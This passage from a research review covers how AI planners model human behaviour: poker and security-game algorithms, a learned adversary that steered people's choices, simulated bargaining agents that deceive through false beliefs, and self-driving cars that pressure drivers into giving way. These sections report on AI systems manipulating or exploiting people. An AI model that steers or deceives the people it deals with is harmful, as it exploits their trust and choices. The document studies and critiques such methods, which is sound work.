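| Best response to A60 | +2,170 | −472 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | +582 | +7 |
| Near-equilibrium strategy | +93 | +51 |

The best response to A60 did nearly as badly against the other programs as a player who folds two hands out of three. The restricted response won six times as much from A60 as the near-equilibrium strategy did, and it roughly broke even against the other programs. The near-equilibrium strategy did better against those programs, so the restricted response makes sense only for someone with reason to expect an opponent like A60.

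Even a small error in the model can greatly reduce what a best response wins. Two of the programs came from the same algorithm and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to the first program won 106 against it, but the best response to the second won only 75 against the first. Restricted responses won 111 and 105 in the same two matchups. A restricted response has to guard against surprises, so it relies on broader weaknesses, which similar opponents share.

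These opponents were all programs with fixed strategies, and there were millions of hands of data on each. A planner that deals with people usually has far less data, and people may change their strategies once they start losing.

### Guarding eight gates

Researchers who plan security patrols have tested their models of human behaviour on people, using a leader-follower game. A defender commits to a randomised patrol, and an attacker studies it before choosing a target. The ARMOR software uses this game to schedule patrols at Los Angeles airport, which has eight terminals. In the experiments, three guards protect eight gates, and online participants play the attacker. Participants see how likely each gate is to be guarded and what each side can win or lose there.

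ARMOR and similar systems assumed a perfectly rational attacker, who always chooses the target with the highest expected payoff. *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) gives the payoffs and patrols for one game, which show how fragile a plan built on this assumption can be. The plan makes all eight gates worth about 1 point to the attacker and relies on her to break the tie in the defender's favour. If she does, she attacks gate 2, and the defender earns 5.8 on average. If she instead attacks gate 6, which the plan leaves unguarded, the defender loses 6. She gives up almost nothing by choosing gate 6, so there is little reason to expect her to avoid it.

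In zero-sum games such as rock-paper-scissors or two-player poker, an opponent's mistakes can't hurt a player who sticks to the equilibrium. Most security games are not zero-sum, and an attacker's mistake can hurt the defender more than it hurts the attacker. Assuming that the attacker is perfectly rational is therefore not a cautious choice for the defender.

An algorithm called COBRA handles near-ties by assuming that the attacker might choose any gate whose payoff is within a fixed distance of the best one, and preparing for the worst of these choices. It also allows for bias in how people interpret the probabilities. But it ignores any gate beyond the cut-off. In the same game, COBRA, too, left gate 6 unguarded, and about 10% of participants attacked it. Across the main experiment, about 35% of choices were for gates beyond the cut-off.

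Yang and colleagues' BRQR algorithm replaced the cut-off with quantal response, which gives every gate some probability of being attacked. With BRQR's patrol for the same game, the defender's average result ranges from −3.9 to 3.2, depending on which gate is attacked. A perfectly rational attacker would choose the gate where the defender earns 3.2, so if the attacker makes no mistakes, the defender loses 2.6 points by protecting against them.

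The experiment compared the algorithms in seven games, with at least 80 people facing each patrol. BRQR did significantly better than the plan that assumes a perfectly rational attacker in six games, and significantly better than COBRA in five. It also did better in all seven games than a plan that uses no human model and makes the defender's worst possible result as good as possible. That plan had the most consistent results, but it assigned guards to gates that few people wanted to attack.

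About 67% of choices differed from what perfect rationality predicts. Quantal response gives the same gate the highest probability, so its top prediction for each choice was wrong just as often. But it better predicted how the other choices would be spread over the remaining gates, which matters to a defender who has to divide three guards among eight gates.

### MATCH: planning without a detailed model

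BRQR's success depended on the seven games that the researchers happened to use. In 2012, Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, tested it in 104 games against a new algorithm called MATCH. MATCH doesn't estimate how likely each mistake is. It starts from the gate that is best for the attacker and limits the damage that any other choice can do:

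defender's loss from the attacker's mistake ≤ β × attacker's own loss from it

Pita and colleagues set β to 1 throughout. If the attacker loses 2 points by a mistake, the defender can then lose at most 2 from it. If a choice loses the attacker nothing, the defender can't lose anything from it, which rules out leaving gate 6 unguarded, as the earlier plan did. A very large β gives the plan for a perfectly rational attacker, and a β of zero gives the plan that prepares for the worst gate whatever the attacker wants.

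The experiment had 363 participants, who played 8,823 games. MATCH did significantly better in 44 of the 104 settings and BRQR in six. In the other 54 there was no significant difference. Pita and colleagues summarise this as MATCH doing as well or better in over 90% of settings, but more than half of those are the 54 inconclusive ones.

BRQR did worse partly because it mispredicted people's choices. In 83 of the 100 new settings, a statistical test rejected its predictions of how attackers would spread over the gates. Pita and colleagues then re-estimated λ separately for 15 settings, getting values from 0.01 to 1.39, but this didn't solve the problem. When 41 new participants faced the updated patrols, MATCH was still significantly better in eight settings and BRQR in none, and the test rejected BRQR's predictions in all 15. But the researchers had picked these 15 from the settings where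 BRQR had already lost, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much re-estimating λ would help in general.

The predictions still didn't fit after λ was re-estimated, which suggests that the model was misspecified, not just that λ had been set wrongly. The poor fit alone doesn't show which assumption was wrong, because BRQR assumes both that people choose noisily and that they care about expected payoff.

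### SU-BRQR: changing what attackers want

A year later, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the noise and changed the values. Calculating an expected payoff requires multiplying each reward and penalty by its probability. In their model, people skip the multiplication and add up what they see:

attractiveness of a gate = −9.85 × chance of a guard + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

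The penalty is negative. The logit formula, with λ set to 1, turns attractiveness into probabilities. The three weights came from data on only 33 people playing ten games.

Suppose an attacker chooses between two gates, each with a penalty of −5. Gate A has a reward of 10 and a 50% chance of a guard, so its expected payoff is 2.5. Gate B has a reward of 3 and a 20% chance of a guard, so its expected payoff is 1.4. Ordinary quantal response with λ = 0.76, the value from earlier experiments, predicts that 70% of people will attack A. The new model predicts that 59% will attack B, because the lower chance of a guard outweighs the smaller reward. No value of λ makes ordinary quantal response predict a majority for B.

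The new model's predictions passed the statistical test in 51% of the 100 earlier settings, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response. The researchers then built an algorithm, SU-BRQR, on this model and tested it with 547 participants and 11,102 games in total. The main comparison used 22 sets of payoffs, chosen partly because the competing algorithms would patrol differently on them.

| Attackers | SU-BRQR significantly better than MATCH | No significant difference | MATCH significantly better |
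|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 gates | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Security experts, 8 gates | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

These results reverse the earlier finding on human models, but mostly because SU-BRQR used corrected estimates of what attackers valued. Those estimates mattered more than the choice between a detailed model and a robust plan. MATCH also improved when the researchers gave it the same estimates, beating its original version in 11 settings and losing in three. When they also tuned β, SU-BRQR's lead over MATCH shrank to five wins against three, with 14 undecided. The tuning used SU-BRQR's predictions, so MATCH then relied on a human model too.

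The experts were 27 current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. Their estimated λ was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the online workers, so they responded somewhat more precisely to expected payoffs. They were still far from perfectly rational. Against these experts, SU-BRQR outperformed the plan designed for a perfectly rational attacker in all 22 settings, and significantly so in 19, even though its weights came from online workers.

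With 24 gates, by contrast, Nguyen and colleagues had to re-estimate the weights to restore most of SU-BRQR's lead. The weight on the chance of a guard rose from 9.85 to 15.29. As with λ, the model's form transferred to the new setting better than the estimated values did.

The attackers in these experiments saw the patrol probabilities before they chose, so they didn't need to predict the defender. Yang and colleagues give this as their reason for using quantal response without level-k. The experiments therefore provide strong evidence that noise and values matter, but almost none about depth of reasoning. Depth could matter for a real attacker who has watched a patrol for only a few days and has to guess the rest.

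Later laboratory work supports using subjective values. In *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, Dehghani Abbasi, Short and colleagues compared ten models of people who repeatedly collected rewards at metro stations while avoiding patrols. Models with subjective values clearly outperformed ordinary quantal response. Participants also misjudged probabilities in the opposite direction from what prospect theory, a leading theory of risky choice, predicts, so adding that theory's usual correction would have made the model worse.

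These were all online games with small payments. Airports and coast guards use game-theoretic patrols, but Yang and colleagues report that the systems in use at the time assumed perfect rationality, so their use isn't field evidence for the behavioural models. They list applying the models to real security as an open problem, and suggest starting with conservative parameters and adjusting them as data arrive. Real attackers have more at stake than online workers and more time to plan, and they could exploit a patrol designed around other people's mistakes.

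### Steering people with a learned model

The participants in the security games were playing thieves, so few people would object to a defender exploiting their mistakes. But the same methods work on people who have done nothing wrong. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) presents a general method for steering people's choices without a theory of why they err.

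The researchers first train a neural network on data from ordinary play to predict people's next choices. A second program, the adversary, then practises on this network, because practising on real people would take too long. It continues until it finds a way to push the network's choices in a chosen direction. Finally, the adversary plays against people, while the network follows each person's choices and predicts the next one.

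In one experiment, people repeatedly chose between two squares. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares, if any, would give a reward. It tried to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task. It placed rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and on the other square when she was unlikely to choose that one, so most of the rewards people saw came from the target.

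The network had learned from 484 people. When the adversary played against 157 new people, they chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards would suggest. The adversary had reached 76% against the network. The gap is fairly small, considering that the network's training data didn't include people's responses to an opponent designed to steer them.

The 70% figure measures control over people's choices, not whether or how much they lost, so the experiment demonstrates steering more than exploitation in the strict sense. The adversary also had the unusual advantage of controlling every reward. A shop or an app that chooses which offers to show has some of this power, but a car at a junction has very little.

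### Opponents who think one level deeper

Dezfouli and colleagues' network contains no levels of reasoning. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) used simulations without human participants to study what a difference in depth of reasoning can do by itself. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money. The receiver can accept the split or reject it, in which case neither gets anything.

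A level-0 sender starts by offering almost nothing, then offers less after an acceptance and more after a rejection. A level-1 receiver knows this and rejects offers until they are good enough. She also knows that some senders make random offers. Rejecting those offers doesn't affect later ones, so she accepts anything above her minimum from them.

A level-2 sender exploits this reasoning. It opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which a level-0 sender would be very unlikely to make. The receiver concludes that the sender is random and stops rejecting. The sender then offers the least she will accept for the rest of the game. It deceives the receiver by creating a false belief, and exploits her by profiting from her response to it.

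A level-3 receiver sees through the trick. She rejects low offers as if her minimum were higher, and the sender, who believes this, may offer more. In each of these pairings, the deeper player gains from reasoning exactly one level above the other.

The advantage disappears when the gap is larger. A level-3 receiver expects either a truly random sender or a level-2 sender pretending to be random. When she meets a truly random sender, she suspects a trick and takes about five rounds to recognise it, while a level-1 receiver needs two. Alon and colleagues connect this false suspicion with paranoia.

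She loses more from her error with a level-0 sender. Its low opening offer is not what a disguised level-2 sender would make, so she decides that the sender must be random. She therefore accepts most of its poor offers, which leads the sender to keep them low. A few rejections would have shown her that it responds to them, but her belief gives her no reason to try. A planner that assumes people reason more deeply than they do could make the same mistake, and the data it collected would seem to confirm its assumption.

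The receiver's suspicion also depends on how precisely it thinks others choose. When Alon and colleagues made all the players choose much more randomly, the level-3 receiver attributed odd offers to a harmless sender choosing carelessly. Assuming too much depth created the most suspicion when the receiver also assumed that every action was deliberate.

Shallow players have some defence. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, point out that a player who can't model a deeper opponent can still notice when its behaviour doesn't match any opponent she expects. When their simulated players detect such a mismatch, they stop relying on their beliefs about the opponent and act defensively, for example by refusing to continue. The threat of refusal makes manipulation less profitable, and the results became more equal in both games they tested. However, an oversensitive detector produces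 false suspicion, even without deep reasoning. A deeper opponent could also learn to stay just below the detection threshold, though this would limit how much it could take.

People may be better protected than these simulated players, whose depth of reasoning is fixed. Alaoui and Penta's experiments suggest that how deeply people reason depends partly on what they expect of their opponent. If so, someone can start to reason further once she realises that a machine is trying to outwit her, but not before.

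### Does a more accurate model protect people?

In a zero-sum game, a planner's wrong model of the person never leaves her worse off than a correct one would. With a correct model, the planner picks the plan that earns it the most, which is also the plan that makes her lose the most. With a wrong model, it earns the same or less, and she gains the full amount of its planning loss. The person who favours rock loses an average of 0.25 a round to a program that models this correctly, and breaks even against one that models her play as random and plays at random itself.

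When both sides want the same thing, planning loss hurts both, so a more accurate model can only help. In most encounters between people and machines, interests are partly shared and partly opposed, and the crossing example shows how a robot can use an accurate model both to protect a person and to take advantage of her. If the robot mistakes a level-2 driver for a level-1 driver, both cross and each loses 100, which a more accurate model would prevent. But suppose the driver always sees the robot's move first and gives way if it crosses. She is then safe from a collision whichever model the robot uses, but she earns 10 by crossing if the robot wrongly expects her to lead and waits, and nothing if it models her correctly, because then it always crosses.

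Robust planning offers people some protection as a side effect. In the poker experiment, hedging against a wrong model cut the planner's winnings against A60 from 2,170 to 582. But the hedge is meant to protect the planner, and a planner that becomes more confident in its model will hedge less.

The planner's goal matters more than the accuracy of its model. Dezfouli and colleagues note that their method can be used cooperatively, and they trained an adversary to produce a fair outcome in a game about exchanging money. Keeping behavioural theories away from machines would do little to prevent exploitation, since the network in their study learned what it needed from records of ordinary choices. Making a robot's model of humans less accurate would bring back the collisions. If the robot's reward gave weight to the driver's payoff, the robot could keep the accurate model and still sometimes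 let her cross first.

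## Robots and cars that assumed the wrong human

Designers of self-driving cars mostly want to influence other drivers, not exploit them. A car that only keeps out of people's way may wait a long time for a gap, so it helps to predict when someone will make room. That prediction can fail if the car's model is wrong about how deeply the driver reasons, how reliably she acts, what she wants, or whether she thinks she should give way.

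### A car that counts on being seen

Sadigh and colleagues developed their leader-follower planner because cars that treat human drivers as moving obstacles drive defensively and are hard for other people to interpret. They estimated the driver's reward function by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the rewards that would make a person's observed actions sensible.

In one of Sadigh and colleagues' examples, a car that treats the human driver as an obstacle merges behind her, while the leader-follower car merges ahead. A car using the same leader-follower planner blocked two lanes to get a driver to move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get the other driver to go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres as signals. In tests with people, the car was able to produce the reactions it was planning for.

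The model assumes that the driver knows the car's plan in advance, that she never makes a mistake, and that the learned reward function describes what she wants. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) relaxed the last two assumptions in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*. Their driver makes errors, and the car can probe her to learn her driving style or how attentive she is. Probing worked significantly better than only watching her. But *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview of this work, still describes the interaction as a leader-follower game, so the driver's role stayed fixed.

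### Eight drivers who break the assumption

Swamy and colleagues used simulations, with no human participants, to test what happens when the leader-follower model is wrong. They started with a simulated driver that fitted the model exactly, then altered the driver in eight ways.

The robot car starts in the middle lane of a three-lane road, ahead of the human, who is in the middle or left lane. Two trucks farther ahead occupy the middle and right lanes, so the robot has to move left. It gets a higher reward by merging in front of the human and getting her to make room than by waiting for her to pass.

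The researchers compared five methods. With the leader-follower model, the robot only had to learn the weights in the driver's reward function. Three other methods used a neural network to predict her actions without any theory of why she took them. One network learned from recordings of the robot driving at a constant speed near her, and one from the robot's own attempts at the task. The third also had examples from a robot that already drove optimally. The fifth method learned by trial and error which actions earn rewards, without predicting the driver's actions.

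The leader-follower robot merged in front of the unaltered driver from the start, although its only data showed her driving alone. In its model, she dislikes being close to other cars, so she will slow down if one moves in. The networks had to learn this reaction from data. Trained only on her solo driving, they predicted that she would not react to the robot, so the robot using them let her pass.

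More data did not help the network trained on the robot's own attempts, because the robot never merged in front of other drivers and so never saw them make room. The network trained on ideal examples eventually did about as well as the leader-follower model, but needed roughly ten times as much data. Trial and error never caught up, even with several orders of magnitude more data than the other methods.

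The altered drivers each contradict the robot's model in a different way.

| Simulated driver | How she differs from the robot's model | What the model has wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Cannot see cars in her blind spots | Role: she may not see the leader |
| Lane prediction | Swerves away if the robot angles slightly towards her lane | Role: she doesn't know the robot's plan |
| Short-sighted | Plans one step ahead instead of five | Planning horizon |
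| Uneven distance | Minds a car in her own lane more than one beside her | Values |
| Limited control | Can accelerate and turn only half as hard | Ability |
| Blind-spot protective | Dislikes having a car in her blind spot | Values |
| Panicking | Drives slowly, and stops if a car is less than two lengths behind | Ability, and a rule of thumb in place of planning |
| Aggressive | Wants to be just in front of the robot | Values |

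None of these changes varies the human's depth of reasoning. The short-sighted driver comes closest, but her planning horizon is only how far into the future she looks, and a driver can look ten seconds ahead without considering what the other car predicts she will do. The list also omits random errors.

The leader-follower robot earned more than the others at first with the altered drivers too. The networks caught up in most cases once they had enough data, but they did not overtake it, even though its model of the driver was now wrong. This is partly because some changes made the task easier. The short-sighted, panicking and limited drivers were slower than the original, which left more room to merge in front of them.

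The robot still earned the most reward with the wrong model, even though the aggressive driver did not make the task easier. The model predicted that she would slow down more than she did, so the robot merged in front of her. With a correct prediction, the robot would have stayed behind her, because its planner looked only a few steps ahead and most of the benefit of merging came later.

Suppose, for illustration, that merging gives the robot a reward of −2 within its planning horizon, because the aggressive driver stays close, and 10 afterwards. With an accurate model of the driver, the robot values merging at −2 and waits. With the wrong model, it predicts that she will drop back, values merging at +1, and merges, which gives it an actual total of 8. The short horizon would have caused a planning loss of 8, but the error in the human model happened to cancel it.

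Swamy and colleagues warn against generalising from this, because a wrong model could combine particularly badly with a short horizon in another environment. They also expect the networks to do better in most tasks if they have enough data of the right kind. The results depend heavily on the task. In an earlier version of the study, the robot came up behind a driver and tried to get her to move out of its lane, and most wrong predictions led to the correct plan.

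The result also depends on how the researchers scored the robot. Cutting in front of a driver determined to stay ahead counted as a success because the robot made faster progress. A reward function that gave more weight to the risk, or to the other driver, might have ranked the methods differently.

The leader-follower model had a greater advantage in another test, where the robot learned from the original driver and then met the altered ones. The model generally did better than the networks, which predicted poorly when drivers were slower than any in the training data. A rough theory of what people want can still apply in situations the training data do not cover.

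### The same model on a German motorway

People had tried Sadigh and colleagues' car only in a top-down simulation. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, compare this to a video game because participants faced no danger and felt no movement. They rebuilt the driver model and checked it against real traffic.

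They used drone recordings of German motorways and picked out all 5,581 cases in which someone made a single lane change to the left. For each case, they estimated the weights in the driver's reward function, then placed a simulated driver with those weights in the same situation. This was close to the best case for the model, because the simulated driver faced the situation her weights came from and knew in advance how every nearby vehicle would move.

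The procedure found no weights for 2,302 of the lane changes. In the other 3,279, the simulated driver changed lanes as the person had done in 40.2% of cases, stayed behind the vehicle in front in 18.1%, hit another vehicle in 26.7% and left the road in 15.0%.

Siebinga and colleagues chose only cases in which a person changed lanes, so 40.2% is not the model's overall accuracy. A model that always predicted a lane change would have scored 100%. The crashes are stronger evidence against the model, because none of the real drivers crashed or left the road.

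Many of the collisions came from the way the model represents danger. It surrounds each vehicle with a zone of fixed shape and penalizes drivers for entering it. A person who moves into a gap in the next lane often enters this zone, though she may be safe because the cars around her are moving at a similar speed. The fitting procedure can only account for her choice by assigning a low weight to avoiding collisions. The simulated driver has that low weight but is still penalized for entering the zone in the next lane, so she stays in her own lane and runs into the car ahead.

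Here the model misrepresents people's values, and learning from data makes the error worse. Siebinga and colleagues expect that with hand-picked weights, the same reward function would mainly mistime lane changes. They recommend measuring danger by the time left before a collision, which research on drivers supports, instead of by distance.

The planning horizon was also far too short. The simulated drivers looked five steps ahead, as in the original work, but each step was one frame of video, so they planned only a fifth of a second ahead. At the average speed in the recordings, a car travels about 6 metres in that time. Someone who pulls out early to pass a distant truck is looking much further ahead. Siebinga and colleagues did not test longer horizons, so some of the failures may come from their version of the model rather than the original.

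Depth of reasoning can't explain the failures. The simulated drivers already knew what everyone else was going to do, so they would have gained nothing by reasoning about it.

The failed fits were a warning that something was wrong. In nearly all of them, the procedure had apparently tried to reward the driver for *not* driving at her preferred speed. But the other 59% of lane changes produced weights without any such warning, and the problem showed only when Siebinga and colleagues ran the simulated drivers. Even then, an average error in distance could have hidden it, since a predicted path can pass close to the real one and still go through another car.

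Even the simulated drivers who changed lanes left smaller safety margins than people did. When they changed lanes, their average closing rate would have caused a collision with the vehicle ahead in about 2 seconds, compared with about 5 seconds for the real drivers. A car that used this model would overestimate how aggressively people drive, and might drive too cautiously as a result. It could also dangerously speed up beside a driver who it wrongly predicted would stay in her lane. Siebinga and colleagues did not put the model in a car, so the planning loss from these errors is unknown.

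### Drivers who wait and drivers who go

*Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021) compared different kinds of reasoning in real traffic. It used 1,678 encounters between a turning car and an oncoming one, recorded at intersections in Canada and Germany. In its models, each driver has a personal safety threshold and chooses every two seconds whether to wait or proceed.

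The level-0 drivers follow one of two rules. An accommodating driver waits if waiting is safe enough for her and otherwise goes, while a non-accommodating driver goes if going is safe enough and otherwise waits. A level-1 driver infers which rules and thresholds are consistent with the other car's actions so far, and best responds. In the equilibrium model, each driver accepts any action that is about as safe as her equilibrium action or meets her own threshold.

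The table gives the percentage of encounters that each model matched. In the quantal level-k model in the last row, a level-0 agent instead chooses the action with the best possible outcome.

| Model | Canada, left turns | Canada, right turns | Germany, left turns | Germany, right turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0, accommodating | 82 | 91 | 92 | 82 |
| Level 0, non-accommodating | 18 | 9 | 8 | 18 |
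| Level 1 | 55 | 65 | 51 | 53 |
| Equilibrium with safety thresholds | 69 | 90 | 70 | 53 |
| Quantal level-k (λ = 0.5) | 34 | 43 | 38 | 44 |

Together, the two level-0 rules match every encounter, but this is weak evidence that people follow them. Sarkar and colleagues take the result as a sign that the rules suit human driving very well, but they counted a match whenever at least one threshold made the observed behaviour fit, and they could choose a new threshold for every driver. A pair of opposite rules with this much freedom can fit almost any behaviour.

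The match rates for each type of turn add up to far more than 100% because the same behaviour often fits several models. A driver who lets an oncoming car pass may be following a habit, obeying the rules of the road, or predicting that the other car won't stop. The results are consistent with Sarkar and colleagues' starting assumption that drivers reason in different ways, but the match rates can't show what share of drivers reasons in each way.

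A model that assumes the wrong kind of reasoning can still match people's behavior by assigning them strange values. The equilibrium model matched more encounters than level 1 in three of the four columns, but only by assuming that nearly everyone was reckless. The average safety threshold in its matches was between −0.84 and −0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1. Sarkar and colleagues find level 1 more plausible because it fits drivers with moderate thresholds, between −0.4 and 0.5 on average.

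The choice of level 0 seems to matter a great deal. Quantal level-k did worse than the new level-1 model everywhere, probably because its level-0 driver considers only the best possible outcome. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because quantal level-k counted as a match only if it gave the observed behaviour a probability of at least 50%.

A closer match with real drivers did not mean fewer crashes. Sarkar and colleagues also simulated a risky merge just before an intersection, with a range of starting speeds and safety thresholds. Level-1 drivers crashed in 5.2% of runs and quantal level-k drivers in 2.6%, because drivers who expect others to be greedy are more careful. Equilibrium drivers crashed in 0.7%, but in the simulation they knew each other's thresholds, so they couldn't misjudge one another as real drivers can.

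### People who prefer a sure thing

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, studied choices in which people seem careless but are avoiding risk. They asked 30 people to imagine driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. Stopping had the better expected result when the light had a 95% chance of turning red, but driving on was better when the chance was 5%. Most people stopped in both cases, whether or not they knew the exact odds or had to answer within eight seconds.

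In other questions, where one option was clearly better, these people chose it 93% of the time, so they were not choosing at random. Quantal response, which roboticists often call the *noisily rational* model, can't describe their choices because no value of λ makes it predict that most people will stop when driving on is better. The security researchers found the same limit with attackers who preferred a poorly guarded gate to a more valuable one.

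Kwon and colleagues' alternative adjusts the payoffs and probabilities according to cumulative prospect theory before applying the logit formula. The modeled driver can then give too much weight to a small chance of a ticket, and more weight to losses than to gains. This model fitted the choices much better than the logit formula alone when the chance of a red light was 5%, and about equally well when it was 95%.

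The better fit shows that quantal response is misspecified for these choices, but not that prospect theory is the right replacement. The new model has six parameters where quantal response has one, and the researchers tested both on the same choices they had used to fit them. A model that flexible would almost certainly reproduce the share of people who stopped. In the crime game that Dehghani Abbasi and colleagues studied, people misjudged probabilities in the opposite direction.

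Kwon and colleagues also tested the two models in a robot arm that built a tower of cups together with a person. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth

0.2 × 105 = 21 points

on average. The noisily rational robot expected its partner to go for the unstable tower and reached for the matching cup. But people built the stable tower in 75% of trials, so the robot often reached for the cup that they wanted and then had to plan a new movement. With the other model, the robot expected the stable tower. The pair finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance, and both differences were statistically significant.

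Only ten people took part, and each completed one measured trial with each robot after ten practice trials. The experiment is still better evidence than the fits because the robot had to act on its predictions. It also shows that a wrong prediction can cause trouble even when little is at stake in the person's choice. The two towers differed by only one point in expected value, and a person who gave up that point for certainty had not obviously made a mistake. The robot was wrong about how she values risk, not about her depth of reasoning or the noise in her choices.

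### Two cooks in one kitchen

An AI can know exactly what its partner in a shared task wants and still be wrong about how she will try to achieve it. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied this problem in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it on a dish for 20 points. They share the score, so neither has any reason to compete.

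At the time, researchers had used *self-play*, in which a system practises against copies of itself, to train AI systems that beat experts at games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues argued that this works in competitive games because an opponent's unexpected mistake only helps the AI, but in cooperative games a partner's mistake can ruin a plan that depended on her. In their small example, the AI picks a path where both players score 8 if the human also chooses well, but she doesn't, and they score 1.

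The researchers trained one agent by self-play and another with a population of three AI agents. A third practised mainly with a simple imitation of human players, built from about 16 recorded games between people for each of five kitchen layouts. The self-play agent scored very well with copies of itself but far worse with a separate imitation of human players. The third agent did much better with that separate imitation.

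Sixty people then played all five layouts, each person with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitation did significantly better overall than the other two. It scored higher than both in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. In those two, the imitation was a poor copy of human play, so this agent had also learned to work with the wrong partner.

The advantage over self-play is less certain than the main result suggests. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games, some because they were incomplete and others because the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With the uncooperative games included, the difference from self-play just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), though the difference from the population-trained agent remained.

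One kitchen was a ring that the cooks could walk around in either direction. For each part of the job, the self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would go the same way round, and when they met a person coming the other way, they kept bumping into her until she gave way. The agent trained with the imitation kept to the shorter path when carrying a plate to collect soup, but tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions. In another kitchen, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots and waited for soup from it while the person filled the other.

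These are errors about role and convention. The game has several equilibria, because either direction around the ring works well if both cooks follow the same one, and the agent learned only one equilibrium by practising with copies of itself. It could not have worked out which direction a person would choose by reasoning more deeply. This is one of Dragan's objections to assuming equilibrium play, and it applies even when the two players have the same goal.

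Planners can also fail when they ignore the randomness in human behavior. Carroll and colleagues tested a planner that computed the best joint plan for both cooks, and it did badly partly because it expected its partner to move as efficiently as possible. In another test, they gave a planner one imitation of human play and paired it with a different imitation, after removing all randomness from both to keep the calculations manageable. The pair often got stuck repeating the same movements until the game ended, and scored far less than a planner that knew its partner exactly. People probably would not have repeated themselves for so long, but the test shows that when a human model leaves out randomness, even a modest error in it can greatly lower the score.

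Real people also adapted to the agents. In a cramped kitchen, the self-play agents always took the same route to deliver soup, even when someone was in the way, and people learned to move. Carroll and colleagues think this is why the self-play agents did less badly with people than with the imitations. The agents' scores with people therefore partly reflect people's efforts to make up for the agents' wrong model.

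Practising with an imitation might instead help because it exposes the agent to more varied situations, whether or not the imitation is realistic. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, since training with a population should have had the same benefit and didn't. But they suggested that an agent trained on many layouts might learn more general ways of working with others. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) takes this approach and selects which layouts the agent practises on. Selecting them by the agent's score led to better cooperation with a simulated human than selecting them by regret in all five test layouts.

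### People who stop giving way

The planners and agents in these studies assume a person will react the same way every time. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption over repeated encounters in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*. They had 11 people interact with a drone and 20 people drive a simulated car next to an autonomous one, for more than 25 encounters each. Existing methods for influencing people worked in the first few encounters, but people later learned to avoid or ignore the robot. For example, a driver who has braked several times for a merging car may start to speed up and close the gap instead.

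Sagheb and colleagues show that Sadigh and colleagues' planner is a special case of a more general one, in which the person's strategy can change in response to what the robot does. Their own robot estimates both the person's current strategy and how its actions will affect that strategy later, so it may choose not to cut in every time. It kept its influence over people for longer than the existing methods did. They count a change in someone's behaviour as influence only if it increases the robot's reward, so this result shows that the robot kept benefiting, but not whether the drivers were better or worse off.

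Here, the leader-follower planner wrongly assumed that people would always follow. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, also from 2025, lets the driver's role change during an encounter and demonstrates this at a simulated intersection.

It is harder to say whether depth of reasoning was involved. A driver who speeds up to block a merging car may have worked out that its plan assumes she will brake. Or she may have learned from experience that she loses time by braking, much as Nagel's players lowered their guesses from round to round without reasoning any more deeply. To tell these explanations apart, experimenters would have to change the car's plan and see whether drivers anticipate the change or react only after it happens.

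Swamy and colleagues assumed a driver who wants to stay ahead of the robot in their simulations to cause problems for the leader-follower model. Sagheb and colleagues' results suggest that a car can create such drivers by repeatedly merging in front of people who would at first have let it in.

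## When people misread the machine

Drivers who learn to block a merging car have understood how it behaves. People can also misjudge a machine. *Confusion* here means a gap between what a machine does and what people around it expect. This is separate from the machine's own mispredictions of people, and either can occur without the other. At the narrow crossing, a robot that wrongly expects the driver to cross will wait, which won't surprise her if she thinks robot cars are timid. A robot that correctly predicts she will give way may still startle her by setting off.

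Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, imagine a self-driving car that has to change lanes quickly to make a right turn. It brakes suddenly and merges behind another car, because speeding up to merge in front would be unsafe. A passenger who knows that the car prioritizes safety far above speed will expect this, but a newer passenger may be frightened, even though the car has not mispredicted anyone's behavior.

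Confusion also affects what people do next, because they choose their actions partly by predicting the machine's. A planner therefore has to consider what people expect it to do, as well as what they want and how they choose.

### Predictable and legible motion

A movement is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. It is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly and confidently infer it from the movement. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, illustrate the difference with handwriting. People take care to write legibly for others, but we wouldn't expect such careful writing in a friend's diary.

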